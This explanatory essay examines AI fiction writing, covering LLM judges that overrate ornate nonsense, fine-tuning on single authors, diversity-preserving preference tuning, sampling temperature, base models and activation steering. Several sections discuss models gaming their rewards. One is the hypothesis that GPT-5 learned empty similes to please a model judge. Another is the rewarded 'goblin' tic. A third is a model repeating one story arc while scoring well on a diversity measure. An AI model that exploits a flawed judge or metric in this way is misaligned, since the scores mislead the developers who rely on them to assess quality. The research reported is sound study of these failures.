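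One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods in Wagner's opera, "corpus" is Latin for body, and a cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, so nothing can bleed through it. The text ends with the apocalypse pooling in a void beneath a fluorescent hum and photons whispering prayers.

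The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. AFP printed no scores, so its report doesn't show how large the difference was.

The nonsense also has rarer words, more imagery and a grander subject than the plain text, and any of these could have raised its scores. A stricter test would compare two ornate passages with nearly the same vocabulary, only one of which makes sense. Equal scores would mean that the judge's ratings don't depend on whether a passage makes sense, while a higher score for the sensible passage would mean that the judge merely prefers ornate prose to flat prose, as many people do.

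Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. This result is harder to explain by a preference for ornament, because ornament has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who took no part in the research, told AFP that this was a way to short-circuit an AI's rational judgment, but that he wasn't sure people are so different. His doubt is reasonable, because someone asked to rate the literary quality of a baffling fragment may assume it comes from a difficult modern poem and rate it generously. Human ratings of the same sentences would show how much of the effect is specific to models, but AFP's report mentions none.

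Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The model could also have picked up the phrases from his published work, through later training or a web search. Either way, recognizing particular phrases would not correct the underlying preference, and Heilig still found the preference in GPT-5.4. His March results don't cover GPT-5.5 or later models.

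### How well models judge fiction

Models overrated impressive-sounding nonsense before GPT-5 existed. Psychologists call a sentence pseudo-profound if it strings together grand words in correct grammar without saying anything, as in "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg et al., 2023) compared human ratings of such sentences, and of mundane and motivational ones, with ratings from GPT-4 and other models. The models ranked the sentences much as people did, but all except one rated the nonsensical ones as more profound than people did. The results also suggested that RLHF strengthens this bias.

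People also overrate such sentences. When Pennycook and colleagues introduced them in 2015, participants rated them, on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. The models' fault is partly an exaggeration of a human one, which supports Shevlin's doubt.

Ordinary stories cause model judges trouble too. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on eleven subjective qualities. The measure was Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, for which the study's version makes an adjustment, it is

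$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of stories that the model and the people put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For surprise, tau was 0.01, so the model and the people agreed on which of two stories was more surprising about 50.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Only elaboration scored above 0.30, a level at which they would agree on about 65% of pairs. Elaboration is also the easiest of these qualities to judge from the surface, since it depends on length and amount of detail.

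This is a serious weakness in a judge of fiction. A judge that can't tell which plots people find surprising may instead rate stories by how surprising their words are, although the study didn't test that.

Model judges also differ. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two of them with human raters. GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human-written ones, and in one instance its ratings ran opposite to those of the human raters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human raters much more closely. A developer's choice of judge could therefore matter a lot.

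*What is Good?* (Moëll, July 2026) seems to contradict Heilig. Moëll had reasoning models rate writing that ranged from canonical literature to informal online posts, then damaged texts in different ways to see what lowered the scores. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.41 points, give or take 0.46, so the true loss may have been zero. Damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points and damaging the voice by 2.3. Moëll calls the difference an order of magnitude, but these figures put it at about six or seven times. If fancy words had been raising the scores, removing them should have lowered the scores more.

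The two results can both be true because Moëll simplified the words in complete texts, while Heilig added to a text of only three sentences. A judge can still credit a simplified text for its structure, but Heilig's sentences offer very little to judge apart from their wording. His additions also changed the rhythm and syntax, which a model may have taken for a distinctive voice. Someone could settle the matter by adding a few senseless similes to a good story and checking whether its score goes up or down.

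Moëll also found that the models' reasons didn't always match their scores. That may be why reasoning didn't help in Heilig's tests. A model that reasons in writing before scoring the teeth sentence could think of the horse buyer itself and then credit GPT-5 with the idea.

### Was GPT-5 trained to please other models?

Heilig hypothesizes that OpenAI optimized GPT-5 to score well with other models, which made its writing less coherent to human readers. Having people judge long stories is slow and expensive, so a developer might use a model instead. If that model gives high scores to rare words in startling combinations and seldom penalizes empty similes, reinforcement learning will produce more empty similes. If another model does the final quality checks, the scores will look excellent and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

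Developers do use models this way. DeepSeek had a model choose the preferred answers for R1. R1's jars of laughter somewhat resemble the German teeth. But Heilig's ratings come from finished models. They show what such a judge would reward, but they can't show whether OpenAI used one for GPT-5's fiction or what instructions OpenAI gave the judge.

Another possible explanation for the ratings is that GPT-5 may write these sentences and rate them highly for the same reason, such as training examples full of ornate prose, without any judge having rewarded them. Heilig found that Anthropic's Claude models praised GPT-5's prose too. That would make Claude a poor check on GPT-5, but it doesn't show where the shared preference came from, since both companies' models learned from much of the same writing.

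OpenAI has described one case in which a faulty reward did change the style of its GPT-5 models. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and one reward signal in its training gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures than to similar answers that didn't. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

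The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and employees noticed its strange affinity for goblins as soon as they tested it.

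This makes Heilig's account more plausible because it shows that OpenAI could accidentally reward a verbal habit and take several versions to find the cause. He has warned that models which judge one another's work could similarly pass on their preferences. But if the habit only started with GPT-5.1, the creature reward can't explain the sentences he found in the original GPT-5. A preference for empty similes would also be harder to remove. A program can search training data for the word "goblin", but every word in the teeth sentence is harmless, so finding the fault requires a reader who understands the sentence.

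In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user blames a high sampling temperature for the model's "light nonsense". The user reports that most of the problems went away after switching to a related model, GPT-5-chat, and setting its temperature to 0. Either change could be responsible for the improvement.

A high temperature would probably cause different mistakes. It affects every token, so it should produce wrong names, broken grammar and plot lapses along with bad similes. A reward for literary effect should concentrate the nonsense in figures of speech and leave the grammar intact, as in the teeth sentence. Temperature also can't explain the ratings, because Heilig gave the judges finished text.

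Researchers could test Heilig's hypothesis directly with an open model. They could train one copy on people's choices between stories and another on a model's choices between the same stories, then ask readers to mark the similes that make no sense, without telling them which copy wrote each story.

### New wording that makes no sense

The teeth sentence would score very high on a count of unseen word sequences, like the one Padmakumar and colleagues used to measure novelty, but so would most random strings of words.

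In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan and colleagues had expert writers closely read passages written by humans and by machines, and judge whether particular expressions were new, made sense on their own and made sense in context. "She counted the horse's teeth" makes sense on its own, but not in a paragraph about setting up a microphone. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

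Expressions with rarer word sequences were somewhat more likely to be creative, but the experts judged creative only about one in ten of the expressions in the most novel quarter. Rarer wording tended to fit its context less well in text by open models, but not in human writing. Human writers seem to depart from common phrasing more often when they have a reason to.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested models as judges of the same expressions. The leading models did much better than chance but had particular difficulty spotting expressions that didn't fit their context. Heilig's hypothesis requires this weakness, which appeared here in ordinary passages that nobody had designed to fool a judge.

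### How far the style is non-human

Heilig made the test sentences, so they can't count as a non-human style. Only GPT-5's own fiction is relevant, and a strange simile isn't enough to put it outside the range of human writing. In the 1920s, French surrealists played a game in which each person added words to a sentence without seeing the rest, and one of the resulting sentences described a corpse drinking new wine.

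GPT-5's prose may be unusual in combining flawless grammar and an orderly plot with frequent meaningless figures of speech. This combination could be rare or absent among human writers. Surrealists usually gave up conventional storytelling as well as sense, and inexperienced writers who produce empty similes often make other mistakes too. To check whether human writers share the combination, researchers would have to count meaningless figures of speech in many GPT-5 stories and in a wide range of human fiction. The link between rare wording and poor fit in open models hints at a real difference, but only in averages.

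A style outside those limits could still lack a voice. The insect simile conveys how small and closely observed the narrator feels, but the teeth simile reveals nothing about the person at the microphone and would fit another narrator's story equally well. If a judge's preferences did produce the teeth simile, it would reflect what the judge rewards, not how the writing model sees anything.

Models may rate these sentences highly because they find a meaning in them that people miss. If so, they should agree on what it is. Researchers could test this by asking several models, separately, to explain both the teeth sentence and a version with its nouns swapped at random. If the explanations of the original agreed much more closely than those of the scrambled version, the original would at least be communicating something to models. High ratings alone can't show this, because a model can give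 a sentence nine out of ten without understanding it.

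## Fine-tuning on one author's books

Further training can change the style an assistant uses by default. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of one author at a time. Trained writers had mostly rejected imitations of famous authors that models wrote from a prompt alone, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's imitations to those by other trained writers.

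### Fifty authors and twenty-eight imitators

Five doctoral students in English helped choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The task was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of them. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content the new passage had to match.

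The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each wrote one passage per author from the same instructions, producing another 150.

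Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the e-books of 30 living authors from the list and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. Each training example used the description as the request and the original excerpt as the answer. They left the passages used in the test out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, and judges compared it with the three human imitations of that author.

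The judges didn't know who had written what. Some chose the better-written passage, while others also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, never one with their own work in it, and so did five of 131 college-educated lay readers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the model's passage:

| Question and judges | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
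|---|---|---|
| Better written, experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Better written, lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Closer in style, experts | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Closer in style, lay readers | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict much more than the lay readers', who had already slightly preferred the models' writing.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the same experiment with 516 general readers and count individual judgments instead of majorities. Experts thought the fine-tuned model's passage was better written 58% of the time and closer to the author's style 74% of the time. For general readers, the figures were 70% and 80%.

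The paper's headline numbers are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the model's passage with probability *p*, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^2$$

On style, the experts chose the model's passage 74% of the time, which is less than three times as often as they chose the human one. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of about 8. It also describes the experts' earlier preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but by the same arithmetic they chose human writing about two and a half to three times as often as the model's.

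The two conditions don't match exactly, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Comparing the conditions author by author removes part of this problem. For the median author, fine-tuning raised the model's share of choices by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. Quality did not improve for six of the 30 authors. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, so the results for individual authors are weak evidence, but the overall shift is large. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with prompting alone.

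The experiment compared the models' writing with that of imitators, not with Robinson's or Rushdie's own, because readers might have recognized the originals. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that the task still required composition, not just pastiche. That is fair for word choice and rhythm, but the instructions supplied the events, so the experiment tested very little of a writer's invention.

### A berry and a statue

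One published pair of passages, one by a human and one by a fine-tuned model, imitates Marilynne Robinson. The narrator thinks about craving, misses a woman named Sylvie and imagines a statue of a woman to whom lost children would come. The human version starts, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." Its narrator is chatty and hesitant, and admits, "I don't know how to put it." The model's version starts, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Its narrator then defends this claim in long, formal sentences about a berry that tastes better in the imagination than in the mouth.

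The model's passage has some of the habits that critics disliked in DeepSeek-R1. Sylvie's absence, for example, "became a presence of its own", a stock paradox. But its images reinforce one another in a way that R1's jar of laughter doesn't. The statue seems to offer the children blossoms she can never give them, so she resembles the berry that is best left on the bush.

An expert judge praised the rhythm of a sentence in which the wind dies, the sun sinks and the moths settle, while a lay judge singled out the berry. Experts generally wrote about perspective, syntax and imagery, while lay readers wrote about how easily a passage flowed. One lay reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts may have favored easy reading too. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers, one said they had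 been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more unusual.

Some of the passage's coherence may come from Robinson's original, which could have been in GPT-4o's initial training data even though the researchers kept it out of the fine-tuning data. They found little shared wording between the models' passages and the originals, which is evidence against copying but doesn't rule out earlier training on the scene.

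Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Experts tended to reject prompted passages that scored high on the detector, but fine-tuning largely removed this tendency. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this change to the removal of quirks such as clichés. Their analysis only partly supports this explanation. Cliché density accounted for 16% of the link between detection and experts' choices, and all three features they measured together accounted for 25%, so most of what the experts disliked in the prompted prose remains unidentified.

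### What training changes that a prompt doesn't

A prompt that names Robinson, or even quotes her at length, changes the text the model is continuing but not its parameters, so the habits from post-training remain and can outweigh the examples. The fully tuned Olmo 3 likewise followed the style of a New Yorker opening only weakly, despite instructions to keep to it.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on one author's books, with the same next-token penalty that trained the base model. If a novelist ends one scene in five in the middle of a conversation, and the assistant does so in one scene in a hundred, training pushes the model towards the novelist's rate without anyone having to notice or describe the habit. A prompt can describe only habits that someone has noticed, and its examples help only as far as the model follows them.

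Supervised fine-tuning narrowed Olmo 3's range, but here it replaced an assistant's manner with a novelist's. The results differed because Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples were largely other models' answers rather than one novelist's books.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of training from that of the amount of text. Fine-tuning used an average of 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, and the researchers didn't try putting whole books into a prompt. Among the fine-tuned models, however, those trained on more text did no better. The median cost per author was $81, including $3 for generating 100,000 words. At $25 per million tokens, the remaining $78 would pay for about three million tokens of training, so evidently it doesn't take much training to displace the assistant's style.

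Fine-tuning replaces the model's usual style with a particular person's. The detector's results suggest that this moved the prose closer to human writing, whereas a statistically non-human style would have to move away from it. The study also doesn't show that a fine-tuned model has a wide range. It includes only one passage from each model, so we can't tell whether the Robinson model would respond to ten identical requests with ten different passages or the same one each time. The model could learn from the short training excerpts how Robinson builds a paragraph, but not how she develops a story over 200 pages.

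Hobbyists have trained literary models too. Some prefer to start from a base model because they find an assistant model's habits hard to train away. They report livelier and more human prose, but they choose the samples themselves. A blind test with readers would be better evidence.

### Rewarding the unusual story

Developers who want variety without copying one writer can change the preference tuning instead. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, give more weight to good stories that differ from the other stories written for the same prompt. They call the difference a story's deviation and measure it as the average distance between its embedding and those of the others. In DPO, their version of the quantity to be reduced is

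$$-\delta_w\,\log\sigma\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

where δ<sub>w</sub> is the deviation of the preferred story and the rest is the ordinary DPO formula. They rescale the deviations so that the smallest is zero and they add up to the number of stories. Suppose four frog stories have deviations of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. A linear rescaling turns these into weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. When the most unusual story wins a comparison, the model learns three times as much from it as from a win by the next most unusual, and it learns nothing from wins by the two most typical.

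Chung and colleagues trained small Llama and Mistral base models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using readers' upvotes to decide which of two stories was better. An unusual story gets credit only if it wins the comparison, so the method doesn't reward strangeness alone. The best Llama model's stories were close to the human stories in variety of meaning and slightly less varied in style. A reward model trained on upvotes scored that Llama model's stories almost as high as GPT-4o's.

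One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Judging by their summaries, all four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone newly promoted, crowned or about to be crowned who doubts himself, and in three of them a loved one offers support. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear who becomes king. The summaries of two of these stories mention no king or other ruler, so some of the variety may come from straying from the prompt.

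Human judges found the new model's sets of stories more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and more often thought they contained the best story (68% against 24%). The judges were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which set, and they read summaries, so they couldn't assess style. Much of the gain over GPT-4o probably comes from the training data, since a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories was also more varied than GPT-4o. The judges found the new model more varied than the ordinary DPO model in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%. The difference in quality between these two models could have been due to chance.

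*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes how the training pairs are chosen. The model writes a group of answers, and a reward model scores them. Suppose the scores of 16 frog stories run from 1.0 to 2.0. Ordinary DPO would pair the best story with the worst. The new method, DivPO, might treat every story above 1.7 as good and every story below 1.3 as poor, then pair the rarest good story with the most typical poor one. Rarity can be measured by a story's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by another model's judgment. The model learns to avoid common failures and to write good stories that it would rarely have produced before.

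DivPO worked well on short answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked a Llama model 10,000 times to invent a person, the share of distinct names, cities and jobs averaged 20% after ordinary DPO and 45% after DivPO. GPT-4o averaged about 1%.

The paper's claim of a 74.6% increase in story diversity comes from a task in which the model only listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. In the test with full stories, the trained models still supplied only the five words, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from them. With the same DivPO setting, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than those based on ordinary DPO's lists, and their quality score was slightly lower. The experiment shows that more varied word lists lead to somewhat more varied wording in the stories, but it hardly tests whether DivPO can teach a model to tell different stories.

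Other researchers take the variety from a base model. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers and use the acceptable ones in DPO pairs. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, train a model to insert marked stretches of looser, base-model-like text into its own writing. People rated the results more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model on additional creative writing before any reinforcement learning, since rewards can only strengthen what a model can already produce.

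### Different subjects, the same arc

All these methods depend on how researchers measure difference. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the usual measures are superficial because they compare only wording or embeddings. It instead compares stories by their emotional arc (the order of good and bad turns) and type of opening. Variety in both still collapsed in a model whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

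This is easy to reconcile with Chung and colleagues' results. A story about a bear prince and one about a president have very different embeddings, even if both open with a description of the weather and move from despair to hope. Each would count as unusual and receive a high weight. If readers slightly prefer hopeful endings, the preferred stories will have more of them, and training will make them more common still. The model can then score well on the measure by changing the subject while repeating the same arc.

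The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis similarly attributes the collapse to preferences hidden in the training signal, which the model exploits and training amplifies. The finding also fits a result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, in which the smaller Olmo 3 models' stories had converged in meaning but still counted as logically distinct by one measure.

Developers could add the emotional arc to their measure of deviation, but a model might then repeat another pattern they hadn't thought to measure. Fine-tuning on complete human stories means developers don't have to list these patterns, because the next-token penalty applies to every regularity in the text. The single-author experiments didn't test this, because their training excerpts were too short to contain most of a story's arc.

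## Attempts to get a non-human voice from a model

Fine-tuning on a novelist's books makes a model's prose more like human writing. Other writers and researchers have tried to make it less human, or have published prose that critics took for a machine's own voice. Some kept the oddest replies to their prompts, some raised the sampling temperature or used base models, and some altered a model's internal state while it wrote.

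### *Pharmako-AI*

K Allado-McDowell, who founded Google's Artists + Machine Intelligence programme, wrote *Pharmako-AI* (2020) over two weeks with GPT-3, which was then a base model. Gaian Systems' *The Infra-Human* describes a launch event where Allado-McDowell explained the process. They typed in a passage of at most a couple of thousand words for GPT-3 to continue, and let it carry on if they liked the result. Otherwise they "pruned it" and nudged the model in another direction.

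The book prints Allado-McDowell's text and GPT-3's in different fonts. According to Dawn Chan's review in Bookforum, Allado-McDowell wrote about half of the 150 or so pages. In the opening chapter, Allado-McDowell watches an elephant seal on the California coast and mourns the knowledge that disappears with each species. GPT-3 continues the lament and eventually writes of "the power of a wave of mind that is self-similar across scales".

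The novelist Bruce Sterling wrote in a blurb that no human being had ever composed a book like it, but he also noted that GPT-3 had been working from "a steady diet of Californian psychedelic texts". Those texts explain the style better than the model's being non-human does. Allado-McDowell dedicated the book to Dale Pendell, who wrote a trilogy on psychoactive plants, and the model continued in that tradition. Chan thought some passages sounded like a wellness guru and others like a stoned student.

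The published exchanges are intact apart from corrections to the grammar, according to Lidia Zuin's interview with Allado-McDowell, which the web page *K Allado-McDowell* (2022) reprints. This establishes who produced the words, but a person can also shape a text by choosing which continuations to keep. Suppose one continuation in 50 is strikingly odd, and the writer looks at ten each time and keeps the oddest. About 18% of the published passages will then be strikingly odd, compared with 2% of the model's output. Each passage also becomes part of the next prompt, so odd passages lead to more odd passages. The interviews don't include the number of continuations Allado-McDowell discarded.

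The model also had no memory between sessions. Images recur across the chapters because Allado-McDowell remembered them and typed them back in. In HOLO's *K Allado-McDowell on the Surprises of Co-Writing a Book with AI*, they recall being surprised when GPT-3 produced an image of a hand axe, which had been their private symbol for technology for years. They add that the model almost seemed to reflect things they were "subconsciously putting in the text".

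Some passages depict a non-human speaker, with GPT-3 discussing what machines are for. But the style is a known human one, and the continuity of thought across the book comes from Allado-McDowell. A critic in Outland doubted that Allado-McDowell's work with GPT-3 merits attention as literature and thought its interest lay in the method.

### *Death of an Author*

The novelist Stephen Marche used tuned models for *Death of an Author* (2023), a detective novella. Marche planned the plot and had ChatGPT write passages in the style of Agatha Christie, Raymond Chandler and others. He polished them with a second program, Sudowrite, and used a third, Cohere, to generate similes. He required that computers generate 95% of the text.

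WIRED's review, *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, found an "alien, computer imprint" in the novel's descriptions. A departing character is "like a record being put back in its sleeve", and a technology company's employees are "digital mountaineers scaling the face of God for a sprig of robotic edelweiss".

Neither simile is especially alien. A record slides smoothly and silently back into its sleeve, so it is a fair image for a discreet exit. Mountaineers look for edelweiss, and "digital" and "robotic" sound like a satirist's additions, mocking the technology business. Extravagant similes are also a hallmark of the genre; Chandler compared a conspicuous man to a tarantula on a slice of angel food. Marche had asked one program for prose in Chandler's style and another for poetic similes, and he chose to keep these two.

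Marche told The New York Times that he was "100 percent" the creator of the work but that he "didn't create the words". The 95% rule counts words and leaves out his choices of plot, prompts and passages. The narrative follows a human scholar, so the book doesn't try to depict a non-human voice, and a few odd similes can't establish a non-human style. The reviewer's other evidence, such as a staid academic calling his estranged spouse "wifey", suggests a lapse in consistency.

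### A machine voice that people invented

Readers had a firm idea of how a machine would write before most of them had used a language model. Around 2018 the comedian Keaton Patti began posting short film and television scripts that he had written himself, with a caption claiming that he had forced a bot to watch over 1,000 hours of a programme and then write its own version. In his version of *Friends*, two characters are "Chandelier and Monocle", and his baking contest takes place in "The Tent That is England".

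In *Error Message* (2026), the novelist Chandler Klang Smith compares Patti's bot to the aliens in the comedy *Coneheads* and the webcomic *Strange Planet*. Such characters get nearly everything right and a few things comically wrong, in stilted language that readers can easily translate. Smith suggests that Patti's scripts expressed a hope that AI would be "wrong, but recognizably wrong".

People therefore wrote in a "machine voice" as a comic genre, and readers learned to recognize its conventions. When a reviewer calls a simile alien, the judgement may rest partly on these conventions. If a blind test mixed Patti's lines with real output from the models of the time, readers might well say that Patti's sounded more like a machine.

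Real models did make similar mistakes. *Bots of New York*, an online parody that began in 2019, used the early model GPT-2 to write confessional monologues. Smith, who has read unsolicited manuscripts professionally, noticed that the posts were almost never boring and concluded that someone was picking the best. In Vauhini Vara's *Ghosts* (2021), GPT-3 makes repeated attempts to finish an account of the death of Vara's sister, about whom it has no information. At one point it gets stuck in a loop about being a ghost in a spaceship.

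Smith argues that such projects depended on the models' limitations, and that newer commercial models have lost most of the oddness those limitations produced. A writer who wants that effect can still use an older model.

### Raising the temperature

Shanahan and Clarke (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, tried to make GPT-4's writing stranger by varying the sampling temperature. Their imaginary novel is about Effie, a woman in sixteenth-century England who falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the twenty-first century. They wrote the prompt as a critical study of the novel, quoting its opening paragraph and promising a "dreamscape of near-hallucinogenic quality". They then had GPT-4 write the second paragraph at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.4.

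At 0.9, Effie looks out at a familiar village green, and "a strange carriage with no horses thundered past". At 1.4, she wakes among "gaps curtiding walls", and time has "wiled away oblivinging locality".

A simplified case shows what happened in between. Suppose that at each step 100 tokens fit the sentence and share 99% of the probability equally, while 50,000 tokens that don't fit share the remaining 1%. The formula for temperature then gives:

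| Temperature | Draws that don't fit | 20-token sentences with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 6% | 70% |
| 1.4 | 18% | 98% |

Each unsuitable token is still extremely unlikely at a temperature of 1.4, but there are so many that nearly every sentence contains several. Because many tokens are only fragments of words, some of the unsuitable ones create new words. After a fragment such as "obliv", the ending "ion" is normally almost certain, but at a high temperature the model sometimes picks another ending.

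Raising the temperature makes text both stranger and less coherent because the effect on each token depends only on its score. A brilliant word and a senseless fragment can have the same tiny probability, and a higher temperature multiplies both by the same factor. Even when a brilliant word is sampled, the rest of the sentence has to make use of it, and the next token is sampled just as erratically. Once the text contains a few coined words, the model is continuing a passage that already looks like experimental prose, which may be why Shanahan and Clarke were reminded of *Finnegans Wake*.

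Shanahan and Clarke read the passage closely, as if it were a poem. They argue that "oblivinging" suggests both oblivion and living, and that the exclamations about Eve and serpents develop the prompt's imagery of Eden. The imagery is there, since most tokens drawn at temperature 1.4 still fit the context. The case for the coined words is weaker, because a skilled reader can also find meaning in a random blend, as with GPT-5's simile about the teeth of the German language. They could have tested this by giving critics a second version of the passage with coinages taken from an unrelated one.

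The best phrase they report from this temperature uses ordinary words. It compares Effie to "a ripened seed" trying to stretch back into the curve it longs for. They recommend such output as a provocation for a human writer and doubt that it could stand alone, except in very radical contexts.

This is a plausible way to get a statistically non-human style, but an uninteresting one, because pure noise would qualify too. The passage still tells Effie's story from her position. Its oddest features come from the random draw, so they are not evidence of how a model sees anything.

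### What a base model might be hiding

Gwern argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that people who judge language models by ChatGPT mistake the effects of RLHF for the limits of the technology. A chatbot's dull story sets only a lower bound on the model's ability, because sampling can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Gwern says that GPT-3 stories from June 2020 still read well, though GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3 at programming. He speculates that a strong open base model, combined with a search method that looks for novelty, could suddenly transform high-end writing.

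The lower-bound argument is sound, but it can't support Gwern's further inference that the underlying model must be much better than the chatbot. AI judges overwhelmingly preferred stories from the tuned versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model to those from its base version.

Both observations could be true if base models are worse on average but more variable. Suppose the quality of a base model's stories has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while a tuned model's has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The tuned model will usually win a comparison of single stories. But if both follow a bell curve, the best of 100 stories will score about 5.0 for the base model and 3.3 for the tuned one. Somebody has to find that best story, so the quality of a curated sample depends on the curator as well as the model.

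Gwern's later work relies heavily on selection. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern (2025) describes having models brainstorm many ideas, rank them and develop the best, and says that one can finally "curate good stuff out of them". He also asks a model to edit good prose. The edits make the prose sound more like a chatbot's, and he uses the reversed edits as lessons in what to avoid. These methods aim at better writing. Removing the tuning would give a writer access to more of the human voices in the training text.

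In *Automatism for Digital Text Surrealists*, Montfort (2024) claims that base models' true aptitude is for Surrealism. The Surrealists practised automatism, writing without conscious control to release the unconscious. Montfort thinks a model can release the unconscious of a mass of text instead of a mind. He calls the training text the "id of the internet", after Freud's term for the instinctive part of the mind, and describes RLHF as an added superego that restrains it.

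His example is a poem by GPT-NeoX, an open base model, which took over an hour to write it on his laptop with a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 70. The poem begins "My biggest fear is that" and imagines someone in the street turning to the next person and asking, "Are you a dog?" The other person says no, and the first replies, "Oh."

The poem is funny, and its strangeness doesn't depend on broken language. Montfort used a lower temperature than any Shanahan and Clarke tried, and each line follows naturally from the last. The poem has none of the ornate adjectives he notes in the Surrealists' own work, and it would easily pass for a human comedian's joke. This fits his view that the model's writing brings up a collective human unconscious. Montfort chose this one poem, so it can't show how often the model writes this well.

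### Moving a model away from its assistant character

Steering changes the model's computation directly. As a model processes each token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers find a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a trait and add it to the activations while the model writes.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from every other character it can play. They had Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The axis *v* is the difference between the assistant's average and the average of the roles, and steering away from the assistant subtracts a multiple of it:

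$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar h_i,\qquad h\leftarrow h-c\,v$$

Here *h* is the current activation, *h̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average for role *i*, *n* is the number of roles and *c* sets the strength.

The researchers then told the models to act as a lawyer, a debugger or one of 48 other assistant-like characters, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models often answered that they were AI systems. A moderate push made them take on the role fully. Qwen, as a nutritionist, became "Dr. Elara Quinn", with a decade of experience. (Elara is also the favourite name in Olmo 3's stories.)

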